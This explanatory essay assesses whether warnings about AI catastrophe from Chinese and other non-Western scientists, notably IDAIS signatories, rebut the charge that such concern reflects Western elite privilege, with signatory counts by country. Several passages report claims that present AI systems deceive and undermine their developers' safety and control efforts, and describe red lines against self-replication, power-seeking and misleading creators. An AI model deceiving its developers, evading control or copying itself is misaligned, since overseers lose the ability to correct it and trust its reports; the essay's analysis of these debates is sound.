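# Does expert concern about AI catastrophe beyond Western technology circles answer the charge of privilege?

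## The privilege charge and the reply from breadth

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, or people who misuse them, kill very large numbers of people, drive humanity extinct, or put an end to human control for good. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Several of the best-known researchers in the field think such an event possible within decades. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind present-day AI, has put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to the Hong Kong philosopher Brian Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*

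The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives the usual reasoning in three steps. First, it is possible to build a machine far better than any human at the mental skills that matter for taking over the world. Second, engineers could build one fairly soon. Third, unless they give it goals close to human values, it may pursue other goals at human expense. He bases the third step on the ideas that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources. Misuse, by contrast, requires only a person who wants a weapon and an AI system able to help make it.

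People who work on such dangers mostly call their field AI safety. A neighbouring field, AI ethics, deals mainly with harms from present systems, such as discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. Critics, many of them from AI ethics, have argued that concern about AI catastrophe reflects the social position of well-off, mostly white and male Western technologists, an objection that may be called the privilege charge.

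### The charge in its authors' terms

Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times in June 2016. She opened with warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines smarter than people, and called them "hand-wringing" that distracts from the sexism and racism already present in machine-learning systems. In the best-known passage, which the blog Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men", and that "perhaps, for them" the biggest threat was an artificially intelligent "apex predator". For people who already face marginalization or bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". Crawford asserts outright that the warnings are a distraction, but she offers her explanation of the motive behind them only as a possibility.

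Pamela McCorduck, who had known the founders of AI research since the 1960s and wrote much of the field's popular history, made the charge without a "perhaps". The Computer History Museum published a chapter of her 2019 memoir as *Panic and Privilege* (2020), in which she looks back on the alarmed books and articles of the mid-2010s. She attributes the alarm to the threat AI posed to privileged white men: "These guys have always been the smartest one on the block." She adds that very few women wrote about the theme in the same way, though this is a well-placed reader's impression, not a count. The group she accuses is also less fixed than her title suggests, since a page later she writes of "(white or Asian) male intelligence".

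In June 2023, weeks after several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute, a New York research centre on the social consequences of AI, reproduces the editorial's two main complaints. The first is that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which benefits technology firms. The second is that such talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation and leaves out other communities.

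### Four versions of the charge

Crawford, McCorduck and the editors of Nature make at least four different accusations among them, and a person can accept any one and reject the rest.

According to the origin version of the charge, people hold the worry because of their social position, not because of evidence. Stephen Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, works out the mechanism that McCorduck only sketches. He argues that from Aristotle to the colonial empires and the eugenics movement, Western elites justified their rule over others by claiming superior intellect. On his account, people whose standing rests on that claim have the most to lose from a more intelligent machine, because they must either cede their place to it or give up the ideology that put them there. People outside this elite "might be less concerned", because they already live under others who claim to be superior.

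The origin version is true only if the worry is much more common in the accused group than among people who know as much about AI but have a different place in society, and only if status rather than argument produces it. Cave offers a history and a hypothesis, and does not claim to have measured either condition. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides some indirect evidence, using language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. That is what one would expect if people were weighing evidence. But Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasons a speaker gives may not be the ones that moved him, and the origin version is about the reasons that moved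 him. Even if the origin version were fully established, the danger could still be real, since people can fear real things for bad reasons, though their testimony about it would lose its weight.

The interest version of the charge is that worry about catastrophe serves the companies that build AI. Nature's first complaint is of this kind. Suppose the head of an AI firm tells investors that his next model may be dangerous enough to threaten civilization, and they conclude that it must be worth owning. For this version to hold, firms must gain more from talk of catastrophe, through investment or lighter regulation, than they lose through suspicion. That can happen even if everyone is sincere. Some critics also say that firms raise the alarm deliberately, as a decoy. That claim requires evidence of intent, and Häggström calls such claims conspiracy theories. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really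 an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a commentary on the website fast.ai, proposes a better test of sincerity. If the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement believed that present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut their data centres at once and handed control to governments. The test applies only to people who run data centres, so it can't be used to judge the sincerity of a professor who runs none.

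The voice version of the charge is that a narrow group decides for everyone which risks count. Amba Kak, who directed the AI Now Institute at the time, told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". For example, a government might call a summit on AI risk and invite the heads of laboratories and eminent computer scientists, but nobody whose welfare payments an algorithm has stopped. The charge holds only if the people who set the agenda are few and alike, and everyone else lacks a comparable way to change it. On the first condition, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites figures showing that White and Asian, English-speaking men dominate AI research. On the second, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, point to the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves,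 without public deliberation. These frameworks converge on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and only NVIDIA's and Cohere's contain a threshold for racial discrimination. Who sets the agenda matters because narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do, which *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) analyses. The charge does not depend on whether the risk of catastrophe is real, because a narrow group could be correct about the danger and still have had no right to choose for everyone else.

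Crawford mainly makes the priority version of the charge, that the worry draws attention away from harms that people with less power already bear. Silva and Oduro's examples include a health algorithm, already in use, that referred Black patients for care less often than it should have. The Oxford Internet Institute has published a similar view, that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people the technology harms today.

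This version assumes that attention is scarce, so that one cause gains it at the other's expense. Silva and Oduro come closest to measuring this. They had language models sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety research rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78 per cent of ethics papers, and only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The sorting method contributed to this large contrast, because each paper went into one class only and the definition of the ethics class included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial harm would therefore tend to be classed as ethics, whatever its author called it. Safety research could also have overtaken ethics without displacing it, since the yearly number of papers nearly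 tripled over the period and both fields could have grown.

Häggström, who says openly that his sympathies lie with AI safety, reports two early studies that point the other way. Erich Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after the open letters on extinction risk. In an experiment, Daniel Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on ethical problems. Häggström regards neither study as conclusive. He also points out a misquotation. Critics often cite Hinton's remark that the replacement of humans by digital intelligence is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", and Silva and Oduro end the quotation there. Hinton's sentence went on to say that bias and discrimination, which critics accuse his side of ignoring, "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

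### The reply from breadth

One reply to the privilege charge is that other people are also worried about AI catastrophe. No single text seems to make this reply in full, using Chinese scientists as evidence against the charge, so the argument has to be reconstructed from the way writers cite such people. Let G stand for the accused group of well-off, mostly white and male Western technologists.

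1. If membership of G explains concern about AI catastrophe, then the concern should be confined to G, or nearly so.
2. Many people outside G share the concern.
3. So membership of G does not explain it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first comes from people who make the privilege charge. Cave expects people outside the elite to be less worried, and McCorduck treats the silence of women as a clue. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) still lists existential risk from superintelligence among the worries of Western countries and gives other regions different ones, such as political stability in the Middle East. Critics can soften the premise, however, by suggesting that status anxiety may explain the worry in San Francisco while something else explains it in Beijing. The reply then has to argue that a common explanation is better. If an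 engineer in one city and a professor in the other hold very different places in society but reach the same view, their shared knowledge of the technology seems more likely to be the cause than their differing circumstances.

Three kinds of evidence are used to support the second premise. The most striking comes from Chinese scientists, above all those who have signed joint warnings with Western colleagues in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of invited meetings that began in 2023. For example, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body* relays a press report from the eve of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the report, Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, and several other Chinese academics had signed a warning that advanced AI would pose an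 "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. They called for an international regulator, mandatory registration of advanced systems, and shutdown procedures. Wong opens his case for cooperation between the United States and China with a Capitol Hill panel from April 2026, where the American senator Bernie Sanders brought together two senior Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and two Western ones.

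The second kind of evidence is that other non-Western names appear on public statements about extinction risk. The third is concern among academics outside industry, wherever they live. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, lead with the more than 100 AI professors who signed that year's extinction statement, and argue that one can discuss present harms as well. Andy Matuschak, in a page of personal notes titled *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, concludes that AI risk is "not a niche fear".

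The closest thing to an explicit reply is *Nature and the Machines* (2023), by Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, which answers the Nature editorial. They write that the people who are worried include leading scientists from both universities and companies, and that "These are not fringe figures." Price and Connelly are themselves participants in the debate, since both have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their point is narrower than the reply from breadth. They defend the expertise of those who are worried, concede that by no means all leading scientists agree, and say nothing about China or privilege.

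MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, makes a similar argument against a critic who had judged people worried about AI partly by how odd they looked. It names ten respectable researchers, six of them at universities or research institutes and four at companies. All ten worked in North America or Europe, and nine were men. The list could count against the view that only cranks or industry were worried, but it would not have answered McCorduck's objection. MIRI also held that such lists matter little once the arguments have been given, because argument "screens off evidence from authority", so a reader who can weigh the reasons no longer needs to ask who gave them. By 2025 the claim of breadth had moved beyond scientists. When Prince Harry and Steve Bannon signed a letter against superintelligence, Max Tegmark,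 whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that the dispute used to be "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism had now gone mainstream.

How much these names prove depends on how G is defined. Crawford's article described affluent white men, but her post announcing it, which the Twitter account pennmkse passed on, spoke of "billionaires". Nature's editors had executives and technologists in mind. A computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing is plainly outside Crawford's group and arguably inside Nature's. The reverse is true of a white philosophy professor at Oxford.

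### The diffusion rejoinder

Critics may answer with what can be called the diffusion rejoinder, which holds that the concern began in one elite and spread to others connected with it. On this view, a longer list of countries shows how far a network reaches, not that people in each country arrived at the concern separately. Ten people alarmed by the same book are closer to one witness than to ten. Some evidence supports the rejoinder. Silva and Oduro describe AI safety as an insular community with its own terminology and overlapping sources of funding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and reports that some of its leading figures later joined international forums and signed a global statement on extinction. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it silly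 to assume that China has no such conversation of its own, but adds that many younger Chinese researchers follow the international one on X. Even Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian academic and one of the most prominent converts, says in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that he had read several books on the subject before he changed his mind, though he did not take them seriously until he saw from ChatGPT how fast the technology was moving. If the rejoinder is right, premise 2 can be true and still give the conclusion little support, because the reply needs people who reached the same view independently, not by hearing it from one another or from a common source.

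## The Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The origin version of the charge calls for a comparison with people who know AI equally well but live in a different society. The Chinese signatories of the International Dialogues on AI Safety come closest to providing it. They have signed statements about catastrophe at five meetings, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford (October 2023) and in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026).

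### The main Chinese signatories

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports that Yao expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as a person, sooner than people had anticipated. He also points out that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Yao is known for his work in the theory of computation, where researchers prove in advance what a procedure will do. A theorist in any country could object, as he does, that nobody can do this for the new systems.

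Zhang Ya-Qin is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and a former president of the search company Baidu. He and Yao convened the first dialogue with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Two of the four founders were therefore Chinese, and they helped start the dialogues rather than just accepting a Western invitation.

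Two more of the leading signatories have technical backgrounds. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI and is a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He now leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*.

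Xue Lan and Fu Ying have standing in policy rather than in AI research. Xue is a scholar of public policy who runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, directs the university's Center for International Security and Strategy. Their signatures show that the concern has reached people close to Chinese policy. They are weaker evidence for the technical case, on which Xue and Fu presumably rely on colleagues, as most policy scholars do.

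### How a statement comes about

The four founders lend the series their authority, but a small organisation runs it. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, ran the first meeting with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation. Since 2024 the Safe AI Forum has hosted the meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI and, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. It finds a partner for each meeting: the Beijing Academy of AI in Beijing, the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in Shanghai, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in London. Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, so two of the five meetings had Chinese partners whose leaders also signed statements.

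The organisers invite computer scientists, governance scholars and some people from companies. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) describes the aim of the first meeting as preventing worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction". Researchers who dismiss such risks have little reason to travel to England to discuss them, so we can't infer from the signatures what share of Chinese scientists is worried, only that some very eminent ones are.

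Participants work out the text in the first part of the meeting. In Beijing they spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation, and ended it with an agreed statement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the same order in Venice, where the group drafted in the first half and presented the result to policy experts in the second. None of these accounts says who writes the first draft, which would be useful to know because a signatory who edits a paragraph has contributed less of the thinking in it than the one who wrote it.

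The Venice statement shows signs of real editing, however. Nathan Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute and edits its magazine, printed the recommendations as the meeting closed. In the version printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), independent funds for safety research should grow to a third of AI research and development, but in the final text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the target is "a significant fraction". The definition of a safety case, the argument a developer must make before releasing a powerful model, also changed. Gardels's version requires developers to show a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner", while the final text requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Gardels probably had an earlier draft. If so, somebody objected to the number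 and somebody wanted a stricter test, and the final statement contains what everyone could accept, which may be less than some signatories believe.

A signature doesn't prove that the signatory helped draft the statement. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reports that Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined the Venice discussions remotely. It also lists Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, among the guests who arrived on the second day, after the scientists' main discussions, and she signed too. Some participants also attend without signing. More than twenty people came to Ditchley Park, and Tsinghua AIR writes that only some of them signed. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not on the published list of signatories, although two of his researchers are. People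 have many reasons for not signing a document, but the fact that some don't sign makes it less likely that the others do so merely out of politeness.

Afterwards the scientists take the text to officials and executives. In Beijing they met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Shanghai they again briefed senior officials and technology executives. Zhang Ya-Qin has claimed that many governments, including China's, used the statements as a reference when they wrote policy. He is a founder of the series and gave no example, so the claim is best taken as his impression.

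### The five statements

The Ditchley Park statement contains the plainest claim, a warning of an "existential risk to humanity". Its signatories described several ways this could happen: terrorists could use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, systems could escape human control altogether, and even well-behaved systems could weaken existing institutions. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the text in English and Chinese. The Chinese version is, if anything, stronger, because it uses *jiang* (将), which normally means "will", where the English has "may pose". This could be a translator's choice, but Tsinghua AIR published the same wording on its own website, so the Chinese signatories did not give their home audience a milder version.

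This seems to be the warning behind the press report that circulated before the Bletchley Park summit, though the text calls for an "international coordination process" rather than the regulator mentioned in that report. Besides registration and shutdown procedures, the signatories asked governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They tied shutdown to red lines, limits that no system may cross. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The interest version of the privilege charge holds that talk of catastrophe is meant to win companies lighter regulation. These demands weigh against it because they would put more obligations on companies.

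In Beijing the group drew up a list of red lines for AI. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) quotes the group's central claim that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Under the red lines, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its power. No system should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Nor should any system mislead its creators about how likely it is to do any of these things. The signatories compared the task with the scientific and governmental cooperation that helped to avert nuclear war. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, though one might expect agreement among people whom the organisers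 had invited to discuss them.

The first two red lines matter most for the privilege charge because they concern a machine that copies itself and gathers power. This is the "apex predator" that Kate Crawford considered a preoccupation of affluent white men, yet in March 2024 Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng and both Zhangs signed a call to forbid it.

The statement signed in Venice six months later no longer used the word "existential". The signatories warned that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", and that such risks could arrive at any time. Most of the statement was about institutions. The signatories wanted states to set up authorities able to detect AI incidents and to agree on emergency plans, including tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response. They wanted developers to have to make a safety case before releasing any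 model above a set threshold. They also wanted researchers to develop ways for one country to check another's claims about safety, as inspectors do under arms treaties. Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, complained that the statement was "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they would come about. That is a fair criticism of the Venice text taken alone, but the text refers back to the Beijing red lines, which are fairly specific.

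The Shanghai meeting was about deception. Earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, but this time the signatories wrote that some present systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts", and supported this with several case studies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) quotes a further warning, of growing evidence that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China and whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, took the shift to the present tense as a sign of urgency. The group asked for safety tests before and after release, red lines that an international body could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design rather than made safe later.

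At its meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17 to 19 April 2026, the group turned to misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full statement. The signatories predicted that within a year criminals and terrorists with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. Such attacks could shut down hospitals, water supplies or the electrical grid. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, as AI systems help people design dangerous pathogens that they could not design today, possibly causing mass casualties.

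Their requests were correspondingly practical. They asked governments to harden critical infrastructure and learn to test models themselves. They asked developers to give defenders early access and delay wider release when a model's cyber capabilities pass an agreed threshold, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted companies that make custom DNA and RNA to be required to screen orders. The English version puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese version at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, so these figures are evidently not estimates.

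### The signatories by country

IDAIS lists 32 signatories to the Shanghai statement. Fourteen of them work at Chinese institutions, counting Concordia AI as Chinese. Five of the fourteen are at Tsinghua, two at Fudan University, two at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank. The other three are from two companies and Concordia AI. Fu Ying is listed without an institution, but she has a post at Tsinghua, and including her makes the Chinese total fifteen.

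Of the others, six work at American institutions, two at Canadian, two at British and one at a Swiss institution. Three work for the Safe AI Forum, the organiser, and three are listed without an institution. Excluding the organiser's staff, slightly more than half of the signatories are affiliated with Chinese institutions.

The table compares the Shanghai list with the three earlier ones. It counts Fu Ying as Chinese wherever she signed. The organisers' lists for Beijing and Venice differ by one or two names between versions, but this does not affect the pattern.

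| Meeting | Signatories | At Chinese institutions | At other non-Western institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 25 | 13 | 1 (Singapore) |
| Venice, 2024 | 33 | 12 | 2 (Singapore) |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 0 |

The Chinese share of signatories depends heavily on the venue. It was about a fifth in England, a third in Italy and half in China. The rise from four Chinese names in October 2023 to thirteen in March 2024 may therefore reflect how many more Chinese researchers could attend a meeting in Beijing, rather than a spread of concern through Chinese science in five months. The core signatories changed less. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell have signed all five statements; Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that all four signed the London statement. Xue Lan and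 Fu Ying signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang signed the first three statements but not the fourth.

No African, Latin American or South Asian institution appears on any of these four lists. Apart from Singapore, "non-Western" here means Chinese. That is not a fault, since the series set out to bring Chinese and Western scientists together, but it limits what the dialogues can support. They are evidence that the worry exists among top scientists in China, the other leading AI power, but not that it exists in places like Lagos, São Paulo or Dhaka.

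Even that limited evidence seriously weakens one form of the origin version. If fear of AI catastrophe came from being white and Western, Yao and Zeng should not have it, yet they have repeatedly signed statements expressing it. Stephen Cave's mechanism, the fear of losing a standing built on intelligence, is harder to refute, because a Turing Award winner in Beijing has as much of that standing to lose as one in Montreal. Pamela McCorduck's version already included Asian men, and five of the six leading Chinese signatories are men. A critic can therefore keep the explanation by status if he gives up the explanation by race and region, but he then needs evidence for it other than who is worried and who is not.

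### From extinction to misuse

The statements' subject changed between 2023 and 2026, so they don't all support the reply equally. All five concern AI catastrophe, including misuse, but the privilege charge was aimed at the narrower fear of a machine that surpasses people and takes over. Nobody has argued that only a privileged Westerner would worry about an attack on a hospital's computers, so the London statement adds little to the case against the origin version, however many Chinese scientists signed it. The Ditchley Park, Beijing and Shanghai statements provide most of the evidence against it, because their signatories warned of systems that escape control, seek power or deceive the people who built them.

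The signatories may have changed focus in response to evidence. By 2025 they could cite models that undermined their developers' controls, and by 2026 models that found security flaws in every major operating system and browser. These findings seem to explain a shift from rival minds to computer crime better than a fear of losing their own rank would.

Diplomacy could also explain this sequence. The London statement is addressed to states, names the United States and China, and opens with the "common threat" of attacks by non-state groups. Both governments can agree that terrorists with cyberweapons endanger them without conceding anything about their own AI programmes. Agreement on whether advanced AI might end humanity is harder to reach and commits them to more. Both explanations could be true, and the texts alone are not enough to choose between them.

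The new emphasis helps somewhat against the priority version of the charge. The London signatories wrote about damage in the coming year to services that poor people depend on as much as rich people do, and asked for particular attention to regions with weak biological defences. But the texts from Ditchley Park, Venice and London still leave out the harms that Crawford had in mind, and none of them mentions discrimination.

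The Chinese signatories have not dropped the older worry either. The London statement ends by naming loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems as one of the risks ahead. Eleven days after that meeting, Xue Lan spoke on the panel Bernie Sanders had convened on Capitol Hill. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a notice from Xue's institute, gives the event's title as "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation".

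## Who signed the public statements, by country and by employer

The dialogues are by invitation only. Public statements are open to many more people, and they provide the other two kinds of evidence for the reply from breadth: signatories from the rest of the non-Western world, and academics outside industry. The lists usually give each signatory's post, so readers can check who signed.

### The extinction statement

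The *Statement on AI Risk* has the best-known list of signatories. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence, in which the signatories call for making it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and compare that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

More than 370 AI experts and industry professionals had signed the statement at launch, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. It found three Chinese experts among them, less than 1 per cent of the total. They were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included "AI professors from Chinese universities" in its short list of notable signatories, along with three Turing Award winners and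 the heads of the leading laboratories. If TechNode's count was complete, the phrase referred to these three people. The organisers confirmed every signatory by email or personal contact.

By October 2024 the list had grown to include at least five people at universities or research institutes in mainland China. The new signatories among them were Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University. The number rises to nine with the signatories from SenseTime, ByteDance, the China business of the phone maker HTC, and Concordia AI. The list also included three professors from KAIST, South Korea's leading technical university, and others from the universities of Tokyo, Keio and Waseda in Japan.

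Unlike the four dialogue lists counted earlier, the extinction statement has several signatories from African, Latin American and South Asian institutions. Hema Murthy, retired from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, signed it, as did Shrisha Rao of IIIT-Bangalore, Fabio González of the National University of Colombia and Alexandre Falcão of the State University of Campinas in Brazil. So did a philosophy professor at North South University in Dhaka. People at four South African universities also signed, but of these only Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand is listed as a computer scientist. The others include a haematologist and a professor in a school of arts.

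Rosman and Falcão can be used in the comparison that the origin version of the charge requires, but a haematologist's signature shows only that the worry has reached a well-educated person in Cape Town. The great majority of signatories work in North America or Europe.

### Longer lists and different claims

The two big statements of 2025 drew in more kinds of people, partly because they asked them to agree to something else.

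The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Extinction appears only in the preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete and goes on to lost freedom, dignity and control. Someone who expects nothing worse than mass unemployment could therefore sign the statement in good conscience.

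The statement had over 800 signatories at launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*. By late July 2026 the statement's own website showed 71,390, of whom 5,000 had signed through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's index of its open letters seems to give a much higher figure, 134,015, so the total is best treated as approximate. It is not broken down by country, and most signatories are members of the public, whose signatures are evidence of popular support rather than expert opinion. The statement's demand for public buy-in is relevant to the voice version of the charge, because it would take the decision to build superintelligent AI away from the people who now make it.

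The other statement is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. They launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI", with working enforcement, "by the end of 2026". More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed it at the start, and by July 2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations.

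The Global Call for AI Red Lines has the widest geographic range of the three statements. Its most prominent signatories include former presidents of Colombia and Peru, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and four of the leading Chinese participants in the dialogues: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang. Other individual signatories include a director in the Lagos State Ministry of Education, a judge of Senegal's supreme court, the head of a digital-policy group in Tanzania, a former chairman of Indonesia's information commission and a professor at the University of São Paulo. Organisations from Nepal, Bangladesh, the Gambia and Vietnam have also signed. Not every entry is further evidence of expert concern, because the Bangladeshi network appears twice and the full list of individuals includes school pupils.

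The text they endorsed warns that meaningful human control may become increasingly difficult, which is close to the worry about catastrophe, but lists this alongside disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". It does not use the word "extinction" or name the red lines. The organisers suggest some, including bans on mass surveillance and on systems that copy themselves without permission, but say the campaign does not endorse any in particular. A human-rights lawyer and a researcher who fears a machine takeover can therefore both sign with different red lines in mind.

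Nine years after her article on affluent white men, Kate Crawford signed the same call as Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. Her signature doesn't necessarily mean she changed her mind, because the call covers harms she has written about throughout her career. But anyone who counts all 300 signatories as worried about AI catastrophe has to include Crawford, one of the people who made the privilege charge.

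The lists also overlap. Zeng, Zhan and Ya-Qin Zhang signed both the extinction statement and the red-lines call. So did Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, Jinwoo Shin of KAIST, Satoshi Kurihara of Keio and Alexander Flor of the University of the Philippines. Adding up the non-Western names on several statements would count some people two or three times.

### What a signature commits a person to

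People could sign even the extinction statement, the most explicit of the three, without believing that AI would cause extinction. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed it and explained on his blog within days that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". He thought AI was a risk worth taking seriously, but not one that would end the species.

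For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of an older letter about their reasons for signing. In that letter, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The press treated it as a warning of doom, but few of the interviewees expected doom. They were more often troubled by the speed at which companies were competing, and many doubted that a pause would happen. The study is small, covers only people who agreed to talk, and records opinions from spring 2023 that some of them may since have revised. Its findings do not carry over to the extinction statement, which has a different text. The study does show that signatories' reasons can differ considerably from those in the letter they sign, and that learning their reasons requires asking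 them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can manage them. More than 100 experts worked on it. Over thirty countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, backed the report and nominated people to its advisory panel. Panel members have to read drafts and object to what seems wrong, which takes far more thought than signing a one-sentence warning. Governments also chose the panel, so it was not a self-selected group of people who were already alarmed.

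Those are real advantages over a signatory list, but contributors do not declare any belief about catastrophe. The report describes experts as divided over how likely a loss of control is, and someone who thinks it very unlikely can help write that passage. The organisers of the red-lines campaign say the 2026 edition recognises red lines as an emerging concept in governance, which is well short of recommending them.

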